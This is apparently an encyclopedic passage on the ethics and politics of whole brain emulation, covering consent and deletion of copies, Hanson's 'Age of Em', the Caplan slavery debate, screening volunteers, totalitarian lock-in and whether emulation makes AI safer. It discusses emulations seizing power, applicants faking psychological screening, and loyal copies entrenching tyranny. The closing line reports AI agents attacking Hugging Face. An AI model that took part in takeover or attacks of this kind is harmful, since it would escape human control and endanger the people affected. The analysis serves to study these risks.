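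The principle also inherits gaps in existing rules. Laboratories face few restrictions on what they do to invertebrates, so it would give an emulated fly little protection. Applying it may also lead people to underestimate how badly software can fare. Sandberg told Ars Technica that software might experience something even worse than suffering, which a comparison with a living rat would not reveal.

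### Consent, damaged copies and deletion

Since scanning a human brain would probably destroy it, Sandberg compared the procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A volunteer can accept that risk for herself, but the emulation has to live with the result. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) points out that an emulation cannot agree to its own creation before it exists. Unlike a newborn child, it would at least remember having volunteered. But someone who agreed to a scan has not necessarily agreed to the working conditions of her ten-thousandth copy, or to edits nobody had thought of when she signed.

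Flawed early scans might produce emulations with brain damage. Sandberg thought their makers would have a duty to care for them. If doctors may not end the life of a living person in the same condition, researchers may not delete the emulation either. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his warning that this could leave many emulated "patients" who need a lot of resources but have no realistic chance of a cure.

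Researchers could pause a damaged emulation, which would then feel nothing, and they might later learn how to repair it. Sandberg left open whether it is acceptable to store a damaged emulation while trying to make a better one. But storage costs little and a paused emulation cannot complain, so the laboratory would have little reason to keep looking for a repair.

Deleting an emulation is hard to judge because death usually combines several harms. It may be painful, and it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. An emulation restored from yesterday's backup loses only a day, which Sandberg described as a partial death. Deleting one of two copies that separated a minute ago would be a similar loss. If they separated ten years ago, deleting one would be much more like killing a person, and there is no obvious point in between when a partial loss becomes a killing.

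Sandberg also considered an emulation that volunteers for a painful or lethal experiment on the understanding that the operator will delete the suffering copy and restart a backup. Current ethical rules forbid some experiments even when scientists perform them on themselves, though he noted that views on acceptable risk have changed over time. The arrangement has a flaw that ordinary self-experiments lack, because the restored emulation would remember agreeing but not the pain. It might readily agree again and again, and the copy that knew what the experiment was like would no longer exist to refuse.

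Some philosophers think that nobody should create conscious software. Thomas Metzinger compared the first such machines to infants whom scientists had engineered to have cognitive deficits for research. The machines would suffer from their defects and have no political lobby. Sandberg was more hopeful that careful researchers could proceed without cruelty, but they would have to recognise distress in a damaged mind that may be unable to express it.

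### The society in *The Age of Em*

Sandberg was mostly concerned with laboratories. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an entire society of copies, in more detail than anyone had before. It builds on his argument that copying would push wages down to the cost of hardware. Most emulations would descend from a tiny, carefully chosen group, and he thinks the best guide to their character is the few hundred most productive people alive today. They would live in dense cities of computers, where the economy might double every month, while humans lived elsewhere on their investments. The era might last only a year or two, but fast emulations would experience it as thousands of years.

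As in Shulman's scheme, much of the work would be done by short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs". At a thousand times human speed, a spur finishes an eight-hour shift in 29 seconds. When its job is done, it either ends or retires. Retirement is cheap because a retired spur can run very slowly, and its running cost falls roughly in proportion to its speed. A spur slowed to a thousandth of its working speed could last a thousand times as long for the same money, though it would not experience any more time.

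Hanson thought most of these lives would be worth living, partly because selection would favour people who were glad to exist. Poor emulations would spend much of their time working, but they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness or sudden death. Most jobs would be at least modestly challenging, and poverty would hurt less where nearly everyone was poor. He also pointed out that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and about a billion still do.

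This would be hard to check by asking the emulations. Suppose one of them starts 99 spurs every day, each of which works for ten hours and then ends, while the original rests for those ten hours. After a year, the original will remember only leisure, although 99% of the hours lived were work. Her account of a pleasant life would be sincere but would reveal little about the lives of the spurs.

### Would owners choose slaves?

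Hanson's colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), granted the premise for the sake of argument but expected a much bleaker outcome. He asked why owners who could copy anyone wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who would serve without complaint. He also saw no reason owners wouldn't threaten them with pain. Hanson's book had argued that employers today hardly ever use pain, so it is probably a poor way to motivate people in advanced jobs. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if employers tried it. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and he thought their fear of execution motivated them powerfully.

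In July 2016 Caplan clarified that he expected a large majority of emulations to be "effectively slaves", because most people would not see them as human and so they would not count as human under the law either. According to Hanson's summary in *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan also argued that humans would at first control both whose brains were copied and the conditions in which the copies woke up. In another post that month, Caplan predicted that people would treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like videogame characters, because people tend to lose sympathy when something that looks human turns out to be a machine.

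In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had never ruled out slavery but saw no good reason to expect it for most emulations. He argued that most people in history have not been slaves, even when competition was strong. Threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical labour, and employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly use other motives. In *The Future of Slavery*, he treated control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, all of which a slave has lost. An owner might therefore hold one without the others.

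On docility, Hanson replied that human workers have always varied in how long they work and how submissive they are. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, yet we easily recognise them as human. Caplan thought that if owners copied robot-like people and enslaved them, at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson did not think docility mattered much for most of the book.

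Hanson is probably right that torture would be a bad way to run a design office, but his argument covers only owners who want good work, not a sadist or an employer with dull work and no interest in the workers' happiness. His historical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because no human slave has been as helpless as an emulation could be. Chomanski borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which B is vulnerable to A if B needs something to flourish and can get it only from A, who is free to withhold it. An emulation needs hardware even to exist, and anyone with access to that hardware could erase or alter the emulation.

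Chomanski argues that protecting emulations depends more on institutions than on individual virtue. Emulations become less vulnerable as the number of independent providers rises, and he favours a competitive system with many centres of power over a single central protector. An emulation that could move to another host would regain something like a free worker's ability to quit. But if the first host secretly kept the file, a copy would stay behind. The right to leave would therefore have to include a right to have the old file deleted, and somebody would have to check that the host had deleted it.

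Caplan did not consider widespread slavery among emulations a reason to stop them. He hoped the age of emulations would come because docile copies would pose no serious threat to humans, though he thought its arrival extremely unlikely. He saw a large danger if the copies were not docile. If each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in one human year, the chance of a seizure within that year would be about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered only a "reasonable hope" that humans would keep their wealth. Choosing docile people to copy would protect humans from an uprising, but it would also make the copies easier to abuse and would not protect humans from whoever gave the copies their orders.

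A docile worker might still be happy, and one who loves serving her employer and never wants to leave may have a better life than a restless free worker. But her happiness would depend on an owner who could sell her, change her job or edit her, and she would be the least likely to object.

### An economy with nobody to serve

In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander worried that such an economy might eventually serve nobody. He imagined a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. If its shareholders and customers are also automated companies, the firms can keep trading and growing even though no person wants anything they make. This resembles Bostrom's "Mindless Outsourcers", but it arises from a series of ordinary business decisions.

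Hanson did not think competition would strip minds down so far. In his reply to Caplan, he said he had already explained to Alexander why extreme submission and workaholism seemed implausible. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested keeping the intellect and removing self-awareness, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this without disabling the rest. Another reader asked what the emulations would produce, and for whom. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling and communication.

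The first answer holds as long as engineers do not understand the brain, which Hanson assumes, but it gives no reason to think they never will. The second explains who would use the goods, but it would hardly satisfy Alexander. If copies make computers mainly so that more copies can make more computers, the economy is worth having only if the copies' lives are good in themselves. Hanson thinks they would be, so his defence of the economy depends on that claim.

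### How scale changes the sum

An operator with one saved state could run 10,000 copies at ten times human speed. In each hour of clock time, the copies would together live through 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 subjective hours. An eighty-year human life lasts about 700,000 hours, so they would live through the equivalent of a lifetime every seven hours.

If 1% of that time were agonising, each hour would contain 1,000 hours of agony. Suffering on a large scale could also happen by accident, even if the operator meant no harm. If a software fault started causing constant pain on a Friday evening and nobody noticed for 60 hours, the copies would have suffered for six million hours, or nearly 700 years, by Monday morning. Deleting them would end the pain and leave no injured survivors, so the disaster would be easy to hide.

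Each copy would suffer for 600 hours, so none would experience that total. But nobody experiences the total suffering of a famine either, and most people still think a famine is worse when it affects more people.

It is harder to say whether identical copies count separately. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether living the same conscious life N times is roughly N times as valuable as living it once, or only about as valuable. He imagines isolated emulations with identical surroundings and identical random inputs, so every copy has exactly the same experiences. If duplicates count only once, the 10,000 copies would contribute ten subjective hours per hour instead of 100,000. This discount would rarely apply to workers, who would have different tasks and soon diverge. It matters more for identical tests or punishments, where an operator could claim that the ten-thousandth run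 did no additional harm.

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017) discuss artificial minds in general. They define a suffering risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They argue that such risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that people with very different values have reason to prevent them. A superintelligent AI could cause such suffering or help to avoid it.

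One abusive operator would fall far short of that definition. Humanity's eight billion people live through eight billion hours every hour, and matching that would take 80,000 operations of the size described above. An economy like Hanson's could exceed that total. Whether it would be a catastrophe would depend on how many of the hours were bad, and even a small share might outweigh all present human misery.

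### Safety work as mistreatment

Testing, confining and resetting emulations could make them safer for everyone else, but Bradley and Saad argue that these measures could easily wrong the emulations seriously. Their main example is Emma, an emulation that the fictional company OpenMind creates in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her initial settings are averages of theirs, which leaves her too incoherent to have beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or in psychosis. After about another million years of trial and error, she can think coherently and the safety tests begin.

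Bradley and Saad examine common safety techniques, including confinement, surveillance and changes to a system's goals, and identify ten ethical challenges involving wrongs such as deception, destruction and inflicting suffering. The conflict between safety and ethical treatment is hard to avoid in Shulman's loyalty tests, where testers have to lie because a staged chance to betray the group reveals little unless the copy believes it is real.

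Emma is a composite rather than a model of one person, and an accurate scan of a healthy volunteer should not need millions of years of repair. A volunteer could also agree to some tests in advance, as people do when they apply for secret work. But the first scans will probably be inaccurate, and an emulation that dislikes the tests may be unable to quit.

Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating emulations and aligning them, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems. They do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible, and they do not recommend releasing emulations without safeguards. They also see an advantage in considering emulations now, because useful ones are not imminent and so nobody yet has a commercial reason to dismiss their interests.

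### If emulations feel nothing

Concern for the copies may be misplaced, because a program might behave exactly like a suffering person and feel nothing. This could happen if consciousness comes from the way brains convert information between electrical and chemical forms, a possibility Mandelbaum raised.

Sandberg thought that philosophers might learn something by building a human emulation and asking whether it was conscious or in pain. Its answer would be weak evidence, because an accurate emulation of someone who believes she is conscious will reproduce her claim to be conscious. But the answer would come from a process with the same structure as the one that makes living people report pain. That should matter to someone who thinks consciousness depends on this structure, but not to someone who thinks it depends on biology.

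Suppose there is only a 1% chance that emulations are conscious. The 10,000 copies then produce an expected 1,000 conscious hours per hour, as many as 1,000 living people. If one copy is conscious, the others almost certainly are too, so the operator faces a 99% chance of harming none of them and a 1% chance of harming all of them. Someone who ignores small probabilities might accept that gamble, but factory owners do not usually accept a 1% chance of torturing their entire workforce.

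Bradley and Saad hold that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. Sandberg went further and thought it better to assume that emulated people have feelings and rights. In *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, he was also agnostic about whether moral status requires experience. Even proof that emulations feel nothing might therefore not settle how to treat them.

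Emulation could still do harm if the copies felt nothing. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press release about Sandberg's paper, mentions that he discussed "zombies", the philosophers' term for beings that act like people but have no experience. If emulations were zombies, a volunteer who let technicians destroy her brain in the hope of waking up in a computer would die. If everyone were replaced in this way, there would be no suffering because nobody left could feel anything.

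Switching off pain signals, checking for distress and limiting the number of copies in an untested experiment would cause few problems even if emulations turned out to feel nothing. Giving every copy a vote or a permanent right to run would cause far more, because anyone who could afford the hardware could create voters, as Sandberg noted, or dependants whom others would have to support. Uncertainty about whether emulations can feel is therefore a strong reason to adopt the first group of protections before the first human emulation runs, but a much weaker reason to give every copy full legal equality at once.

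## Who is copied and who commands the copies (2018–2022)

Laws against mistreating emulations would offer little protection if the people running the computers ignored them or an emulation took power and repealed them. Between 2018 and 2022, several authors asked whose brains technicians should scan first and what could happen if the wrong person commanded the copies.

### Choosing the first volunteer

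In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) assume that the first emulation will start with the memories, values and personality of the volunteer who is copied, and that it will inevitably become superintelligent. They therefore compare choosing the volunteer to choosing what sort of god to have.

Feygin and colleagues look for lessons in how people have filled other unusual roles. The first American astronauts went through long training, and a similar period would give people who volunteer to be scanned time to change their minds. The Human Genome Project barred staff at its laboratories from donating DNA, partly because they might feel pressure to take part. Feygin and colleagues would exclude the emulation team and its relatives for the same reason.

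Their ideal volunteer is between 21 and 65, has been happy for a long time, and is friendly, charitable and averse to conflict. This person values achievement, independence and the welfare of others but cares little for power. Their selection criteria would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violence or a diagnosis such as antisocial personality disorder, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

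Applicants would first fill in a form and write a short essay on why they wanted to be emulated. Those who qualified would then take personality tests, made a bit long and tedious to discourage people who were not serious. Finally, a small group would live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so the researchers could see what they were like when they were not preparing an application.

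Feygin and colleagues think that, if no other controls exist, the first emulation's most important task will be to develop safeguards for humanity, so the volunteer would need experience in AI research. Feygin and colleagues would prefer to emulate a team of AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them behaved badly. Like Eckersley and Sandberg, they want this to happen early, while a shortage of computing power still limits what emulations can do.

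Some of these requirements conflict. Few people are experts in AI safety, and the rule against choosing anyone connected with the project would exclude some of them. A passive volunteer who avoids conflict might be unlikely to start a revolt but might also obey a bad order. The paper also relies on research linking certain values to happiness, but that research does not show that happy people can be trusted with power.

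The paper's claim that superintelligence is inevitable rests mainly on an emulation's speed, memory and access to information. If emulations stayed at roughly human ability, the first person emulated would matter less than the person copied most, who might be someone else. The paper also predicts that people will know how to contain emulations by the time they can make them, but does not explain how.

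The larger weakness is that the procedure assumes a conscientious project will choose on behalf of humanity. A government that wanted obedient soldiers could follow the same three stages with a different list of virtues.

### Malevolent volunteers

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on keeping the worst people out. They describe malevolence using four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Many people have these traits to a slight degree, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few who have at least some of them to an extreme degree.

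They point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who all seem to have had such traits and ruled during some of history's worst atrocities. They admit that ideology and political instability might explain much of the harm, and that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great damage. But some people who rose within autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, used their power quite differently. This suggests that a ruler's character can matter a great deal where institutions do little to restrain it, and a ruler with an army of loyal copies would face even less restraint.

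Althaus and Baumann think it is crucial to screen people for malevolence before emulating them, especially the first few, who might have enormous influence. If the screening worked, it could make malevolence much rarer among emulations than among humans. They add in a footnote that competition might bring malevolence back, which fits Eckersley's worry about theft of computing time.

### Can a test catch someone who expects it?

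The most dangerous people are probably the hardest to detect. A psychopath with poor self-control may end up in prison, where psychologists can study him, but a patient and charming one may never be diagnosed. Feygin and colleagues' rule against volunteers with certain diagnoses and convictions would mostly exclude people who had already failed to hide their problems, along with many harmless people with mental illnesses.

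A volunteer who hoped to gain immortality and perhaps great power would have a strong motive to cheat. Althaus and Baumann note that a clever person can lie in an interview or a questionnaire. Former colleagues might be more honest, but the candidate might have charmed, bribed or threatened them. Brain scans that detected pleasure at another person's pain would be harder to fool. But researchers would need to study psychopaths to develop such a test, and they would mostly have access to those who had been caught.

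An example with invented figures shows how much a few skilled liars could matter. Suppose 10,000 people volunteer and 100 of them are malevolent. A test rejects 90% of malevolent people who cannot fake their answers, but also 10% of non-malevolent people. If nobody can fake, 10 malevolent people pass along with 8,910 others, so the test cuts the malevolent share from 1% to about 0.1%. If 20 of the 100 can fake perfectly, 28 pass and the share is about 0.3%. Repeating the test would remove most of the eight who cannot fake, but none of the 20 who can.

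How the project uses the results matters even more. Suppose it considers only volunteers with perfect scores. All 20 fakers have one, but perhaps only 1% of the decent volunteers (99 people) do. About one in six finalists is then malevolent, a far higher share than among the original applicants. A safer method would be to treat the test as a minimum standard and draw lots among everyone who met it. Althaus and Baumann mention in a footnote that choosing leaders at random would at least make them no more malevolent than the population. A lottery among volunteers cannot guarantee this, because the chance of power may attract malevolent people, but it would remove the advantage that fakers gain from perfect scores.

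Emulating a team would be more dangerous than emulating a single volunteer if one emulation could take over alone, but much safer if a takeover would need the support of most members. If each member has a 0.3% chance of being malevolent, a team of ten has about a 3% chance of including at least one malevolent person.

Testers could also use Shulman's staged situations after scanning, but volunteers could prepare for those. Screening therefore seems worth doing, but it can only lower the odds. It also gives power to whoever runs it. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could falsely label opponents as psychopaths. They also worry that people selecting genes for future children might treat independence as an "antisocial" trait. A ruler choosing whom to copy could do the same.

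### How a regime could become permanent

Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with advanced AI and an emulation of his own mind. They count locked-in rule by such a person as an existential risk, and also as a risk of enormous suffering, because nobody would be left to restrain the ruler's sadism.

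A dictator today needs soldiers, technicians and officials, and the regime falls if enough of them stop cooperating. Shulman had pointed out that loyal copies would remove this limit. According to *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), twentieth-century totalitarian governments tried to turn ordinary people into willing servants and killed more than 100 million civilians. A ruler with emulations could instead copy people who were already willing to serve.

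Subordinates also start preparing for a successor as a dictator grows old. An emulated dictator would not age, and a backup could replace one destroyed by accident or assassination.

The death of a leader has been a serious problem for totalitarian governments. In extracts from his chapter, published on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan observes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Hitler's regime ended when it was defeated in war. Caplan asks whether these regimes had to be short-lived or were just unlucky, and concludes that "succession is the key to longevity".

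A later Econlib post gives one reason a founder's successors are often milder. The founder may be a bloodthirsty believer who takes great risks, but a stable regime attracts cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. An emulated founder would never have to hand over power to them.

An undying ruler could still lose a war or fall to a coup. Suppose, using invented figures, that a mortal dictator rules for 25 years on average, each change of leader has a one in three chance of ending the tyranny, and all other dangers together have a 0.5% chance of ending it each year. Emulating the leader would remove the succession risk but leave the 0.5% annual risk, so a permanent regime would also need loyal copies.

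| Type of regime | Chance of surviving 250 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mortal rulers, 0.5% yearly risk from other causes | 0.5% | Almost none |
| Emulated ruler, 0.5% yearly risk from other causes | 29% | 0.7% |
| Emulated ruler with loyal copies and no strong rivals, 0.01% yearly risk | 98% | 90% |

Caplan also argued that a totalitarian state competing with free ones must let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall dangerously behind, but that what they learn may weaken their faith in the regime. He therefore feared world government, which would remove the outside influence. An emulated ruler would partly solve this problem even without world government, because there would be no future leaders to shield from foreign ideas. The regime's scientists would still need to know what foreigners were doing, but they could all be copies of one mind tested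 for loyalty.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000, a figure he discussed again on Econlib in 2008. Spread evenly, that would be about 0.5% a century. The charity 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, thinks 5% is much too high. Both views are personal judgements, since there has never been a world government.

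### Digital people and preserved minds

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, wrote about the subject in 2021 on his blog Cold Takes. The "digital people" he describes in his *Digital People FAQ* are essentially emulations. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he argues that copying them could make the economy double every year or even every month. He also considers who would control the world they lived in.

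A dictator today cannot prevent every bad harvest, smuggled book or secret meeting. If the population consisted of digital people in a virtual environment, whoever ran the software could decide what they saw and whom they met. If a protest movement appeared, the operator could reset the environment to a time before the movement began, so the protesters could never learn from their mistakes.

This would be a much deeper form of control than censorship, but resetting a city to last month would also erase a month of its scientific work, unless the operator saved the results and explained them to scientists who did not remember producing them. A regime facing strong rivals could not risk this often. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky later named lock-in as a weak point of his series and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

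Hanson replied in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepted that operators could read the surface of an emulation's thoughts, but did not expect this to help rulers much more than hearing everything people said and controlling their news and education. He thought rebels could communicate indirectly, and that lazy, corrupt or rebellious enforcers might help them. He worried more that most emulations would live in one or a few big cities, which would make a world government more likely.

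Corrupt enforcers have saved many people from bad governments, but this would be less likely if every enforcer were a copy of someone the regime chose for honesty and zeal.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that if lock-in is coming soon, it has little to do with how digital life differs from ordinary life. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research organisation Forethought dates to October 2022, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the related argument that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years or more. Such institutions would not have to use emulations, but emulations could give them a way to keep a record of what their founders wanted.

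A written constitution cannot cover every future case, and later judges may interpret it in ways that would have horrified its founders. An institution could instead store the founders' minds. When a new question arose, the institution could run a copy of a founder from the saved state, explain the case, record the answer and shut the copy down before its views could change. Even a thousand years later, a copy could rule on a case with the values the founder held when the state was saved.

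Keeping the file intact would probably be the easy part. Suppose an institution stores five copies in different places, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and replaces any lost copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all five in one year is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Over a million years, it is about one in 10,000. This holds only if the losses are independent, and a war or a faulty storage system could destroy all five at once.

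Preserving a founder's mind protects his values better than it protects his power, because a founder woken after a thousand years would know only what others told him about the world he woke into. Officials could leave out awkward facts, or restart him and change the story until he gave the ruling they wanted. An institution might guard against this by having separate teams brief separate copies and comparing the answers, but it would then depend on those teams staying honest.

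### Would copies of a tyrant fight each other?

Copies of a dictator who could not bear to share power would presumably be unable to share it with each other. An ordinary selfish person might, before being copied, want the copies to cooperate, for the reasons Shulman gave. But someone who has murdered old friends to keep power would be a poor candidate for such an arrangement, and each copy would know that the other was capable of doing the same to it.

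If a ruler made 100 copies of himself to govern 100 provinces, and each had a 0.1% chance of rebelling in any year, the chance of at least one rebellion would be about 10% in the first year and 63% within ten years. This risk to the ruler would exist even if one regime already controlled the whole world, whereas most other grounds for hope depend on how widely power was spread at the start.

A cautious tyrant could mostly avoid it by copying a loyal official to govern the provinces, running only one instance of himself and keeping his backups paused. He would then have to trust whoever could start the backups. An official who controlled them might delete them, or stage a coup by starting a more obedient version and switching off the original.

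Rivalry between copies would also do little to help the regime's subjects if it only replaced one copy with another. The new ruler would have almost the same character and beliefs as the old one, so the same values would stay locked in. The fighting might give other people a chance to escape or rebel, but only if some of them still controlled weapons, computers or territory.

### Rivals and reluctant officials

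If several countries had emulations, a dictator in one of them would face armies and scientists as numerous as his own. Free countries could take in refugees, broadcast news and show that people could live differently. Dispersing power among countries is probably the best protection against a worldwide tyranny, but it works only if power is dispersed at the start and stays that way. If Karnofsky is right that the economy could double every month, a country that began six months before an equally capable rival would have an economy 2⁶ = 64 times the size of the rival's when the rival began.

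Rivals would also help less if they were tyrants. Several permanent dictatorships could share the world, each using the threat from the others to justify its rule. People would then be better off than under a single dictatorship only if some of the regimes were milder and let people in.

Ordinary officials might prevent the system from being built. Until copies can do the work, a ruler needs surgeons, programmers, chip makers and guards, and some of them will understand what the project is for. They could refuse to help, leak the plans or install a hidden fault. A general who would soon be replaced by copies of a more obedient general also has a selfish reason to resist.

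This protection is temporary. If 99 programmers out of 100 refuse, the project may fail for lack of staff. Once technicians have emulated the hundredth, the ruler can run as many copies as the work requires and no longer needs the other 99. The ruler could also reach that point without alarming anyone, for example by emulating tax clerks first, then police clerks, then police.

Refusing is also much easier where independent courts, newspapers and employers exist. Someone who leaves a secret project in a free country can take another job and tell a journalist, whereas in a dictatorship the ruler can threaten her family and replace her. Resistance by officials is therefore a good reason for hope where power is still divided, but a weak one in a country that is already a dictatorship.

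Althaus and Baumann think that political instability, especially revolution, makes it easier for malevolent people to rise to power. The arrival of emulation might itself cause such instability, as wages collapse and governments fear falling behind. A democracy could easily grant emergency powers over the first emulations and then be unable to take those powers back, so it should decide who may command emulations before an emergency begins.

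### Making a free society permanent

As Shulman noted, loyal copies could also protect a liberal constitution. Copied police could refuse to arrest an opposition leader, even if a popular president ordered it. Preserved judges could reject every attempt to cancel an election, and no government could replace them by waiting for them to die. If free societies can also become very stable, lock-in is dangerous mainly when the wrong side achieves it first.

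A liberal lock-in would still preserve its founders' mistakes. If the US Supreme Court justices who ruled in 1857 that Black Americans could not be citizens had been preserved, they might still be enforcing that ruling today. A safer design would preserve the rules for changing the law, such as free elections and free speech, and let each generation rewrite the rest. Even this requires deciding who counts as a voter, which is especially hard when people can be copied.

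Whether anyone builds such a system depends on who has power beforehand. People usually accept limits on their own authority when others are strong enough to insist on them. Several governments with emulations might agree that none of them may command the police alone, but a single ruler who already commands every copy would have no one to bargain with and no reason to accept such a limit.

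## The cost of running copies and the lead of other AI (2023–2026)

A ruler who wanted billions of loyal copies would need the computers to run them and a reason to prefer them to other kinds of AI. Recent writers doubt either condition will hold. Their doubts go back to *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom (2014) asked whether people who fear AI should hope that emulation comes first.

### Two dangerous transitions

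Bostrom considered three possible advantages of emulation. People have long experience of human minds, so they would understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's. An emulation might keep the motives of the person scanned. The transition might also be slower, leaving more time to react.

He had doubts about all three. Knowing what a person can do is not enough to predict how they would respond to changes meant to make them far more intelligent. Capturing a person's motives might require a very accurate emulation, and even a decent person might behave badly when tempted with control of the world. He saw no clear reason to expect a slower change, except that emulations would probably use computers less efficiently than AI.

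Emulation would not remove the need to deal with AI. Bostrom expected AI built from scratch to outperform emulations eventually, so a world that developed emulation first would face a second dangerous transition later. Developing AI first would involve only one such transition, because advanced AI would make emulations obsolete for most purposes.

Let a be the risk of existential disaster if AI comes first, e the risk during a transition to emulation, and b the risk during the AI transition that follows it. The total risk with emulation first is

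e + (1 − e) × b

Suppose a is 30%, and emulations would oversee AI well enough to bring b down to 20%. Developing emulation first is then safer only if e is below 12.5%. The total risk is 28% if e is 10%, and 36% if e is 20%.

Bostrom thought that AI would probably pose less risk if emulations came first, because numerous fast emulations would have a better chance of controlling it than ordinary people. He found it very unclear whether the total risk would be lower too. He concluded that only someone quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI directly should find the emulation-first path attractive.

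### Research that stops halfway

Bostrom warned that a project aimed at emulation might instead lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without reproducing any particular person. He thought this kind of AI might be especially unsafe. Engineers who worked out how the cortex learns could use the same method in a machine that had no human motives, long before anybody could scan a whole brain.

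A forum essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, uses this to argue against nearly all such research. Its author agrees that a true human emulation would be very helpful, because it could make itself more intelligent and then somehow stop other AI from killing everyone. But the author thinks solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be "quite bad", because partial knowledge of the brain would help people build AI. The author also thinks partial success is much more likely than a finished emulation.

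Suppose, using invented figures, that a project has a 10% chance of finishing an emulation before AGI arrives, a 30% chance of only speeding AI up, which raises the risk of disaster from 30% to 35%, and a 60% chance of changing nothing. For the project to break even, the finished emulation would have to cut the risk to 15%. If it cut the risk only to 28%, as in the earlier example, the project would do more harm than good.

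One reply to the essay mostly accepted this for emulation research in general but made an exception for whole-brain connectomics, which the commenter thought beneficial. The exception is reasonable. People who want AI to share human motives would like to understand the inborn circuits behind fear or sympathy, and a wiring diagram could help scientists trace them. It would be less useful for learning how the cortex learns, because a scan of dead tissue does not show connections changing. Still, anyone can use a published connectome, including people who care only about making AI more capable.

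In a 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the arrival of advanced AI, an author using the name djbinder tried to estimate how much brain research speeds up AI. A forum profile under the same name belongs to a research analyst at Open Philanthropy with a doctorate in physics. The author says the ideas are their own, but the AI model Claude helped with the estimates and wrote most of the appendices, which contain many of the calculations. The news aggregator PulseAugur headlined its summary *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*, although the memo is an online post that no journal has refereed.

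According to the memo, neuroscience accounts for about 3% of current AI progress. An extra $100 million for emulation would equal about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. It would therefore speed AI up by about 0.2% of a year (0.03 × 0.07), which is less than a day. Few of the main advances in modern AI came directly from studying brains, apart from the basic idea of a neural network and the networks that process images.

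An average of this kind could miss a rare breakthrough. The memo also considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscientists discover something worth five years of AI progress, an average gain of one year per decade. The author calls this assumption generous, but it still makes the fear of neuromorphic AI hard to dismiss for a project costing billions and aimed at the brain's learning rules. For small projects the fear now seems exaggerated, because AI developers have found other ways to make rapid progress.

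### Emulating the safety researchers

Interest in using emulation to make AI safer continued despite Bostrom's doubts. The Carboncopies Foundation discussed the idea at a workshop in 2019, and the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, held another in 2023. Sandberg helped to organise the 2023 workshop, where the researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented a plan for emulating people quickly.

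In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Sandberg and other participants discussed the plan. Its appeal is that emulations of existing safety researchers could run faster than the originals, so nobody would have to slow AI down or make the researchers cleverer. Whether this would help depends on how fast the emulations could run and how early they were ready. If making AI safe takes 20 years of thinking that researchers cannot divide among themselves, the emulations must be ready four years before AGI if they run at five times human speed, or one year before if they run at 20 times.

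Maximilian Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, became interested in emulation because he hoped it would make AI safer. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he says he is now less certain of this because AI is developing so fast. He puts more weight on other uses, such as testing treatments for mental illness on a model before trying them on patients.

The 2026 memo is more sceptical. Sleep loss, common drugs and small genetic differences can all change how a person thinks, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might gradually come to resemble someone on long-term medication. A larger error might leave it effectively drunk or insane. The memo also doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI, because researchers can inspect the inner workings of language models and will have put far more effort into training and testing them.

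The first of these objections is strong, because a safety researcher whose judgment has changed unnoticed could do great damage. The comparison with AI is less convincing, because engineers could also read the state of every simulated neuron, and people have much more experience judging other people than judging AI. Extensive testing did not stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

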